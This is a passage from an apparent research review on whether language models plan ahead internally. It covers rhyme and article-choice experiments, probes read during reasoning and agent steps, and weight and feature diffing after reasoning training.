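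When the researchers traced the causes of "rabbit" backwards, they found important features at the line break, before the second line had begun. The "it" in "grab it" activated features for that sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features fed into others that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the last word to produce "rabbit".

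To test where this choice took effect, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They repeated this at one token after another, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

They then asked whether the planned word also influenced the words before it, and traced what led the model to write "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break were activating features for comparisons, which usually come before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". So this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, over a line of seven words.

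Finally, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The lines varied in how well they led up to that word. After a first line about moonlight, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the whole line prepares for the colour. After a first line about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing before "green" prepares for it. Since the 70% counts only final words, it is evidence of forward planning but much weaker evidence of backward planning.

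It is also unclear how often Claude plans like this without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say their circuits give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Because Claude's weights are not public, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model.

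### Planning in Qwen-3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Hanna and Ameisen used the same kind of circuit to study five open models from one family. Their simplest task had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 whose answers took "a" and 105 whose answers took "an". The model had to choose the article before naming the profession or object. Every model chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", even when "an" was correct. In the larger models, accuracy on "an" rose steadily with size and passed 80% at 14 billion parameters.

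In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, the small models worked out how many dogs remained but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They had the knowledge to compute the number after the verb but did not use that number to choose the verb.

In the circuits, features for the planned word fed into features for the correct article. Ablating the planned-word features made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously got right. When a model had wrongly written "a", boosting these features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect where the answer was "a", presumably because a model can choose the more common article without planning.

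Boosting the planning features had a much weaker effect when the researchers held all other features fixed. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, as one would expect if the model used the planned word to choose the article. If boosting "accountant" also boosted "an" only because their internal directions happened to be similar, holding the other features fixed would have made little difference.

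The models planned much less in poetry. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second. Qwen-3 14B produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuits suggest that the rhyme usually has little influence on how it begins the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of that line then direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, and it retrieves the sound it has to match.

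Steering confirmed that the larger models planned ahead. When the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared two versions of the second line, one the model had written normally and one it had written while steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed both. If the wording of the version written under steering had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often there, but it did so about equally often for both.

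Some exceptions appeared over short distances. In a minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B had an active feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features while the models continued simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that fitted the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding text to fit it.

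### Why other studies find planning in smaller models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more generous conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism" present even in the smallest. When they applied a steering vector toward a new rhyme at the last word of the first line, nearly every model switched to that rhyme about as often as it had rhymed correctly without steering.

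To test for backward planning, the researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model supply a new last word. In one example, a model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", and they deleted "trick". If the model wrote the line to lead up to its rhyme, it should choose a word with that sound more often than chance. All 23 models did. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme favoured that rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs.

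Ma and Rui seem to find the opposite. They patched activations either at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and counted how often the second line took on the other line's rhyme. These are their results when they patched all layers at once:

| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
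| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B uses information at the line break to choose the rhyme, as Claude did. Around layer 30 of 62, influence over the rhyme shifts from the last word of the line to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, probes could also read the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there had almost no effect.

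The measurements mostly agree where they overlap. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of their models, Gemma-3 27B and the older Gemma-2 9B. The disagreement is mainly about what steering at the last word proves. Changing the activations at "brick" may only change which word the model is rhyming with. A model that didn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line, when it attended back to the first, would switch rhymes just as readily. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because a line break has no sound of its own and the model must have moved the rhyme there.

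A model could prepare for a rhyme while still reading it directly from the last word before the line break, so finding no effect at the break itself doesn't rule out planning. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme the model produced, not whether the model prepared for it at earlier words. They also used only five pairs of prompts.

The two tests for backward planning differ in how much a model must prepare for the rhyme in order to pass. Maar and colleagues' test can detect any shift towards the right sound, including one that comes from the last two or three words. Some of that shift may not come from planning. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject would favour more words with that rhyme. Steering vectors built from those lines might carry the subject along with the sound. Hanna and Ameisen's test is more demanding because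 the new line has to make the new rhyme more likely than the old line does, beyond the effect of the steering itself.

The results are fairly consistent if most open models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words of a line. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward but usually affect word choice only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's feature for "night" acts over a similar distance. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both of their criteria, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

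The studies also differ on the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of a question towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", and the article shifted towards the one that fits the new answer in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an" without steering. The link from noun to article may be too weak to determine a model's choice unless steering strengthens it. The steering vector may also contain the article directly, since one set of questions calls for "an" and the other for "a".

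### How far ahead, and how many options

Tests on rhymes and articles don't measure how far ahead a model could look if a task required it. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on tasks with different demands. For each model, they trained a vector-quantized autoencoder to compress each large block of activations into one of a limited number of codes. They then measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. If the code for everything the model computed before its answer shares information with the code for its decision five tokens later, the early computation at least helps predict that decision.

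In an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens matter most, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It lasted much longer when the model had to find a path through a graph. On paths with two unknown nodes between start and goal, the early activations shared more information with the model's choice of the second node than with its choice of the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. That is plausible, but the second node is also easier to find, because it must link directly to the goal and the prompt lists the links.

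They also tested whether a model represents correct answers that it does not give, which they call branch awareness. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy path, with no intermediate nodes in common. When a model trained on next-token prediction gave one correct path, its early activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, where the model was right only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45. Claude's simultaneous features for "rabbit" and "habit" may be a natural example of branch awareness.

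The researchers never changed the activations, so these results are open to the same objection as probes. The results still suggest that the task strongly influences how far ahead a model's computation reaches. The training objective made less difference. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between models trained to predict only the next token and models trained to predict several at once, though one might expect the latter training to encourage planning.

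### What scale alone produces

Larger models plan more even without long-horizon reinforcement learning. In Qwen-3, the ability to choose "an" in anticipation of the next word is absent at 1.7 billion parameters and fairly reliable at 14 billion. Forward planning for rhymes appears at around 8 billion, but backward planning over several words remains rare even at 14 billion. The tested Qwen-3 models had already gone through post-training, and the researchers switched off their written reasoning where necessary. But post-training can't explain the whole trend, because the base versions are slightly better at choosing "an".

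A model's family can matter more than its size. Gemma-3 27B moves information about the rhyme to the line break, but Llama-3 70B doesn't, even though it has more than twice as many parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that reinforcement learning strengthens planning, but they did not test this. In pretraining, a model that fails to anticipate "accountant" and favours "a" still sees the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so the mistake does little harm. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own "a", so poor planning can lower its reward.

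A reasoning-trained model with 14 billion parameters that chose "an" correctly would not support this hypothesis, since Qwen-3 14B already does that. Stronger evidence would be a base model that looked back for its rhyme only at the end of a line before training, but prepared the whole line for the rhyme after training. Even that would be planning over about seven words, whereas a repair to three files can run to hundreds of tokens.

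## Probes compared across base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

Several studies test more directly whether training deepens planning by comparing the internals of models from different stages of training. They cover instruction tuning and reasoning training on single questions. The most informative compare models with the same size and pretraining.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

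Nainani and colleagues applied their two criteria for planning to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, which have the same size, design and pretraining. They used 60 short Python problems from a standard set, all of which the instruction-tuned model had solved, and could classify 24 of them with their method. The instruction-tuned model planned on 13 of these and improvised on 11, meaning that features for a later token had no effect until just before the model wrote it. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

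One problem is to find the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the instruction-tuned model generated the bracket that opens this formula, one of its features was already promoting the "2" in (n + 2). When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model instead generated an incorrect rule that adds 1 to the previous tetrahedral number.

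The base model also had features for the "2", but it had others for a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. It had apparently prepared for two formulas at once and wrote the wrong one.

In another problem, the model has to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The instruction-tuned model had a feature for "sort" active before its first line of code, and it then sorted the digits. The base model prepared for "max" instead and never sorted them. Suppressing the "sort" feature in the instruction-tuned model made it give the base model's wrong answer.

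Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does. The pyramid problem supports this well, since the base model had the right plan and only needed to choose it. The digits problem is weaker evidence, because the researchers found no sign there that the base model had the right plan.

The comparison also favors the instruction-tuned model, because the researchers chose problems it had solved, so the base model could at best tie. This selection doesn't explain why all six of the base model's failures were on planned problems. If the failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, that would happen only about 1% of the time. But the planned problems may have been harder.

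The features came from auxiliary networks trained on the base model and then applied to both models. These networks could have missed a new planning feature created by instruction tuning, so the conclusion that tuning only refines planning is less certain.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions of their Qwen-3 models. The base versions were slightly better than the post-trained versions at choosing "an", but clearly worse on the sentences about dogs leaving a group. On those sentences, both versions were good at choosing "are", but only the post-trained models eventually became good at choosing "is". The base models gave the correct number even after the researchers supplied the wrong verb, so they could do the arithmetic.

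If post-training had strengthened a general ability to plan, it should have helped on both tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the difference comes from the training data, since descriptions of professions resemble pretraining text, while the dog sentences involve mathematics, which post-training emphasises. They measured only the models' choices here and did not build feature circuits for the base models, so a base model might choose the same article through a different mechanism.

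Qwen-3 models have a thinking mode, so their post-training must have taught them to write long reasoning as well as to follow requests. This training did not make them better at anticipating "accountant" when they answered without reasoning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, another kind of post-training, trains a model on people's preferences between answers. *ParaScopes* (2025), a study of what activations encode about future text, cites evidence from Li and colleagues (2024) that this training changes how models represent future information and leads to more structured text. However, structured text is easier to predict, so a probe could read further ahead in it even if the model planned no better.

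### How far ahead a probe can read during reasoning

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied models while they wrote their reasoning. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes the activation h at one token in one layer and computes

h′ = GeLU((h + e)A)B

and then softmax(h′L). The learned vector e tells the probe how many tokens ahead to predict. The learned matrices A and B compress the activation to 256 numbers and expand it again, with a simple nonlinear function, GeLU, in between. L is the model's own output matrix, which the researchers left unchanged.

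Separate probes were trained to predict each of the next eight tokens, the final answer, and the total length of the reasoning. If a model has a detailed plan for its reasoning, the probes should be able to predict all three early on.

They used 12 tasks. Three are artificial and require explicit steps:

- Parity asks whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence of 5 to 100 digits.
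- Cycle gives a list of one-way links that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and asks whether a path connects two points.
- Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum that can be made from a list without using neighbouring numbers.

Five more tasks test mathematics and logic, and the remaining four test knowledge and reading. The researchers turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions so that every task has a small set of possible answers.

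Xu and colleagues probed Qwen3-32B, a reasoning-trained model, and a model they made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They trained the second model on 48,000 problems from the 12 tasks, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 4,096 tokens per attempt, and rewarded it for correct answers and for the right format.

The smaller model learned to reason briefly, averaging about 1,300 characters compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B, but it scored 98.3% on Parity to the larger model's 80.9%. Because the smaller model was trained on these tasks, the researchers treat it as an upper bound on how much a model could plan internally on them.

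Both models solved Parity by going through the sequence and keeping a running count. The researchers measured how much probability the probe gave to the correct answer after each of the last few digits, with 0.5 being chance:

| Position in the count | GRPO-trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits still to count | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One digit still to count | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Last digit just counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |
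| Highest value after the count | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The probe could therefore decode the answer only after the model had finished counting and just had to state whether the total was even or odd. With one digit left, the probe still did no better than chance, although the whole sequence was in the prompt and the model could have found the answer by checking that digit and adjusting its count.

This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning on a task doesn't necessarily produce foresight on it. The smaller model was trained on Parity until it was almost always right, yet it still seems to have computed the answer one digit at a time. The model might have stored the answer earlier in a form the probe couldn't extract, but this is less likely because the same probe read the answer easily one digit later.

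Parity is also unusually hard for transformers, which are known to struggle with it in a single pass. Qwen3-32B scored only 46.8% with thinking disabled. The model could earn the reward by writing the count down, so training gave it no incentive to overcome this limit. A model might still look ahead on tasks where each step is easier.

Similarly, on Cycle, the probes could detect the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, they could often detect it within the first few tokens, though less accurately than the models answered without reasoning.

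The study's only hint that training improves foresight comes from its probes for upcoming tokens. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's five most likely. In the GRPO-trained model, accuracy stayed above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined, but on structured tasks such as Parity and Cycle the probes could predict tokens considerably further ahead. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy was much lower on every task, and the gap was especially large on the structured ones.

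The two models differ in generation, size and training data as well as in their practice on these tasks. Size is an unlikely explanation, because larger models usually plan more and here the smaller one did better. The likelier explanation is that the smaller model writes more predictable text. On Cycle, it writes a numbered list with one link per line, such as "2. v_402 -> v_361". After a few lines, a reader could predict the next number, the arrow and much of the punctuation without knowing where the path leads. Qwen3-32B often inserts remarks like "Wait, let me check that again", which are much harder to predict.

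Ma and Rui's probes did no better than token frequencies at predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, so their longer reach on structured tasks depends heavily on the text and may be weak evidence of planning. To separate the two, Ma and Rui needed to probe Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before GRPO, preferably on the same text that the trained model later wrote. They did not probe the model before GRPO, and they did not change the activations to test whether these predictions affected the output.

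The probes for reasoning length suggest that neither model starts with an outline of the whole solution. On most tasks, the first activations predicted reasoning length poorly. Parity and Subsum were exceptions in the GRPO-trained model, but on those tasks the reasoning grows with the length of the input, which is available from the start. On Cycle, reasoning length depends on the number of links between the two points, which the model can determine only by following them, and the predictions were again unreliable.

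### What a model works out before and during writing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, provide the best-controlled comparison, because they compared seven models with 7 billion parameters that all descend from one base model:

| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | General pretraining only |
| Math | Base | More pretraining, on mathematics |
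| Instruct | Base | Supervised training and reinforcement learning to follow instructions |
| Math-Instruct | Math | The same kind of instruction training |
| R1Distill | Math | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
| OpenR1 | Math-Instruct | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
| SimpleRL | Math | GRPO |

Comparing Math with SimpleRL comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models have the same size and pretraining and differ only in SimpleRL's GRPO training. R1Distill also started from Math, so comparing it with SimpleRL shows how the effects of imitation differ from those of reinforcement learning.

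The researchers tested whether a probe could find the right answer to a problem before the model had written anything. They froze the model, added a few special tokens that mark what the question is about, and trained a linear classifier on the final layer's activation at the last token. They also trained the special tokens and made small adjustments to how the model encodes its input. Because the probe could learn some of the task itself this way, they also tested it on a model with random weights. Its accuracy there was close to chance except on multiple-choice syllogisms, where it reached 55% on the medium level, compared with 25% for guessing.

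Two of the four tasks were logic puzzles. In ZebraPuzzle, the model works out from a set of clues who lives in which house, and in MuseD it chains 3 to 25 syllogisms. The third task used competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and the fourth, HaluEval, tested factual knowledge and needed very little reasoning. All four tasks had true-or-false and multiple-choice versions.

Even the base model had worked out something before writing. On the hardest true-or-false house puzzles, the probe was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and on the hardest true-or-false syllogisms it reached 92%. The researchers then looked for the largest improvement over the base model that any of the other six achieved, both in the probe's accuracy and in the model's written answers:

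| Task | Largest gain in the probe, in points | Largest gain in written answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| House puzzles, hard, true or false | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| House puzzles, hard, multiple choice | 2.95 | 12.75 |
| Syllogisms, hard, true or false | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| Mathematics, true or false | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 12.05 | 54.25 |
| Facts, true or false | 2.42 | 10.81 |
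| Facts, multiple choice | 4.22 | 32.15 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the probe's gains as under 5% in nearly all cases, but on mathematics the gains were more than 10%. The probe still improved less than a quarter as much as the written answers on mathematics. A repeat with four 8-billion-parameter Llama models showed an even larger contrast. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the probe gained nearly half as much as the written answers on one set of easy house puzzles, but considerably less on the others.

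Some of the contrast probably has nothing to do with reasoning. Written answers to the multiple-choice factual questions improved by as much as 32 points, although these questions require hardly any reasoning. The base model may have encoded many of the correct answers but failed to write them in the format that the scoring program required. Part of the gain in written answers may therefore just be better formatting, which would not affect the probe's results.

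The largest gain in the probe's performance may also overstate the effect of post-training. One of the six models compared with the base model is Math, which received more pretraining but no post-training. If the extra mathematics in pretraining made answers easier for the probe to read in advance, models trained from Math would inherit that improvement.

The results for reinforcement learning alone support deeper internal planning even less. The distilled models consistently did better than SimpleRL in both probe accuracy and written answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that on mathematics and house puzzles, some reasoning models got worse at representing the answer in advance after training, although their written answers improved.

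This probe detects whether a model already has the answer, so it would miss a plan that doesn't yet include one. For example, a model might know which clue it will use first and which one next without knowing who lives in House 1. The results are evidence against the idea that training taught models to solve these puzzles before writing, but they don't show whether a model has prepared its first few steps.

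The models differed much more once they started to write. The researchers split each response at its line breaks and trained probes on progressively longer portions of it, up to 5,120 tokens. On house puzzles and mathematics, the right answer generally became easier for the probes to detect as the reasoning went on, most of all in R1Distill and OpenR1. On factual questions, this changed little. On syllogisms, where the probes could detect the answer almost perfectly from the start, it generally became harder to detect, especially in the strong reasoning models.

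Reasoning training therefore seems to help models reach a better internal state by writing, as expected if they had learned to plan in text. But R1Distill and OpenR1 both learned by imitation, so this pattern is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

A model's representations before writing were also a poor predictor of whether it would succeed. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that the probe gives the correct label a higher probability on a problem the model later solves than on one it fails. At 0.5, the probe can't distinguish the two kinds of problem. For Instruct and R1Distill on the hard true-or-false puzzles and mathematics, AUC was between 0.51 and 0.59 before writing and between 0.62 and 0.90 afterwards.

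Training to reason seems to have further weakened the relationship between the model's states before and after reasoning. On true-or-false mathematics, the correlation between the probe's confidence before and after the reasoning was 0.28 for Instruct and only 0.09 for R1Distill. The correlation would probably be much stronger if R1Distill had mostly been writing out a solution it had already found.

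To find out why a model's internal state improves as it writes, Zhang and colleagues gave the Instruct model reasoning written by other models. Its activations then represented the answer about as well as those of the model that wrote the reasoning. Giving it dots, repeated copies of the problem or reasoning about an unrelated problem did not help, so the benefit did not come from extra computation alone. The base model's activations also represented the answer better when it read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

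This is the study's best evidence about what training improves. An untrained model can use a trained model's reasoning well when given it, so much of what it lacks must be the ability to write that reasoning. However, the supplied text may contain most of the solution, and reading a solution is easier than planning one.

### Probing agents for their next actions

The models in these comparisons answered single questions. For agents, a probe that predicts behavior several actions ahead would be more useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained such probes on a language-model agent's activations before and after it wrote its reasoning for the current step. A two-layer probe predicted the next action with 41.5% accuracy before the reasoning and 66.49% after it.

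Activations from after the reasoning were still better for predicting sequences of up to four actions, but activations from before it were better for sequences of five or more. The researchers suggest that written reasoning makes the next action clearer but preserves less of the longer route. If so, an agent may begin each step with a rough idea of its route and lose some of it as it focuses on the next action, at least in a form that a probe can read.

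The size of these effects depends heavily on the probe. With a single-layer probe, accuracy on the next action rose only from 45.5% to 50.6%. Before the reasoning, this simpler probe was more accurate than the two-layer probe, so the two-layer probe must have missed some of the available information. The crossover at five actions is therefore less certain. Probe results also don't show that the agent used the longer route to choose its actions.

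These figures describe what happens when an agent writes its reasoning, not how training changes the agent. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared finished models, so their results can't show whether or how foresight changed during training. Researchers could measure this by applying the same probes to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during a training run.

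The comparison would also need to run every checkpoint on the same transcripts, because training changes how an agent writes and more regular text is easier to predict, as on Cycle. If probes then predicted an action ten steps away more accurately from later checkpoints, training would have changed what the model represents.

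## What changes inside a model after reasoning training

A probe can detect only the information researchers trained it to detect. Model diffing instead starts from whatever reasoning training changed inside the model. To identify new latent planning this way, researchers would need to find a changed feature that causes a later word or step and also shapes the text before it, as "rabbit" did in the carrot couplet. The changed features they have found so far mostly start, stop or redirect written reasoning.

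### Counting the changed weights

The simplest way to see what training changed is to compare a model's weights before and after. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for a range of public models and found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 86% of its weights were effectively unchanged.

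Rounding accounts for part of this. Training software usually runs the model on weights in bfloat16, a number format that holds fewer than three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears when the software rounds the weight. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its rounded value changes. If each training step moves it by 0.000001, that takes about 40 steps in the same direction.

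Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test designed for bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, which makes every update larger, most of the unchanged weights began to change too. Reinforcement learning therefore probably produces updates for most weights, but only some of those updates are large enough to change the stored value after rounding.

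The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, come from versions of a model trained for an unusually long time, over 3,000 steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues, while accuracy fluctuates. However, neither paper separates the effect of longer training from that of longer tasks.

Training can have a large effect even when it changes a small share of a model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed come to about 94 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every weight matrix, and these changes had almost full rank, meaning they can't be reduced to adjustments along a few directions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with much smaller changes, in which adapters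 that changed each matrix along a single direction recovered 73% to 90% of a model's reasoning performance. The weights that reinforcement learning changes could therefore contain a new planning mechanism, but we can't tell from their number whether they do.

### One set of features for two models

To compare what two models represent, researchers need to know which feature in one corresponds to which feature in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for both. It takes the activations a₁ and a₂ that the base model and the trained model compute for the same token, and calculates

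f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so f is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs both activations from this one list:

a₁ ≈ D₁f + c₁

a₂ ≈ D₂f + c₂

Researchers train the matrices and the vectors b, c₁ and c₂ to make both reconstructions accurate with as few active features as possible. Each feature has one column in D₁ and another in D₂, and the size of each column shows how much the feature contributes to that model. The ratio

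size in D₂ / (size in D₁ + size in D₂)

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models share, close to 1 for one that only the trained model has, and close to 0 for one that training removed.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare imitation with reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other was trained with GRPO, with eight attempts per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B.

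The GRPO copy of the smaller model scored 77.0% on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.4% for the imitator and 26.0% for the base model. It also improved on subjects that were not in its training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, its score rose from the base model's 20.1% to 50.5%, while the imitator scored 19.6%.

In every comparison, the trained model shared most of its features with the base model. Imitation produced many features with ratios above 0.8, some close to 1, while GRPO produced very few. Shi and colleagues confirmed this with a crosscoder that covered all three models at once. They conclude that reinforcement learning largely keeps the base model's features and adjusts how strongly the model uses them.

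The learning rate for imitation was 50 times the rate for GRPO, so some of the extra features may come from larger updates rather than from imitation itself. The researchers also compared checkpoints and found that the 50 features most specific to the GRPO model kept changing until late in training, while those most specific to the imitation-trained model settled early. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that features from separate crosscoders may not correspond.

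They then looked for features that explain why the GRPO model improved on other subjects. On each of five question-answering benchmarks, they took the questions that only the GRPO model got right and selected features that were more active in it than in the base model at the last token. Fifty features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one met this criterion on all five benchmarks. Setting them to zero made the GRPO models fail 14% to 46% of these questions. Boosting them in the base models corrected the answers to 12.5% to 56% of the questions.

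Chance may explain part of these large effects, because the base models had answered all of these questions wrongly and any disturbance that changed their answers would have corrected some. The researchers repeated the test on two benchmarks not used to select the features. Boosting corrected 23% to 24% of the questions on LogiQA, which has four options per question, and 28% to 33% on PIQA, which has two. Random guessing would have corrected 25% and 50%. The effect on SciQ, a science benchmark, was 38% in one model and 56% in the other, which guessing explains less well.

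Even if these features cause better answers, nothing suggests that they are planning features. They affect answers to short multiple-choice questions, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether they represent a later step. The crosscoders also covered only one middle layer of each model.

### Modelling the difference directly

A crosscoder compares what two models represent, and can miss changes in how they compute it. The transcoder adapter, introduced by Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, models the change in computation itself. At each layer, it adds a learned correction T to the base model's MLP:

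T(x) = D · ReLU(Ex + b) + c

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_trained(x)

The base MLP stays frozen, so each feature in T represents something that training added or altered. The attention layers come from the trained model.

Hu and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used 8,192 features in each of 28 layers. The base model's preferred next token differed from the trained model's 39.2% of the time. Adding the adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active at once. The adapted model wrote answers as long as the trained model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from training.

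The researchers had a language model sort 7,000 of the features by the passages that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, such as those for punctuation and common words, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% were related to reasoning behaviour. Some of these made words like "Wait" more likely, while others responded to particular phrases or to stages of reasoning, such as revisiting an assumption. Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the training added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms.

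The share of planning features could be higher than 8.6%, because the sorting used only the text in which each feature was active. A feature like the one for "accountant", which leads a model to write "an", would probably have counted as ordinary language. In the shop repair, a feature for the coming edit to `checkout.py` would have looked like any other feature for code.

The adapters also don't explain changes in attention, which is a serious gap for the study of planning because a representation formed at one token can reach later tokens only through attention. If training had changed heads like the five that Ma and Rui found carrying information about the rhyme in Gemma-3 27B, the change would have been present in the adapted model, but no adapter feature would have represented it.

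To test whether attention alone could explain the reasoning, Hu and colleagues combined the trained model's attention with the base model's MLPs and no adapters. This hybrid's answers were about 1,200 tokens long and almost never showed hesitation, so the changes in attention are not enough to produce the long reasoning. But on some mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy rose moderately while its answers grew only slightly longer. Better latent planning would produce this pattern, but so would better knowledge of mathematics, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

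### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning-trained models often write "Wait" and then check or abandon what they have just written. In one case that Hu and colleagues traced in detail, the adapted model correctly concluded that the answer to a competition problem was 70 after about 1,100 tokens, and its most likely next word was "Wait".

The main contributors to the circuit were features that directly promote hesitation words. These drew on the base model's representations and on features that respond only to the formatting around the user's question, which is the same in every conversation. The researchers found no features for checking or uncertainty. If the model had found a reason to doubt its answer, the circuit should have run from the "70" through such features. Circuits for other hesitations looked similar, including one where a typing error had apparently confused the model.

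The researchers then searched all of the about 229,000 adapter features and found 4,812 that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to formatting, together about 2.4% of the total. Removing the first group cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, and removing both cut it to 0.5. The average answer shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. When they added only these two groups to the hybrid, it wrote "wait" 8.2 times per 1,000 tokens, more often than the fully adapted model.

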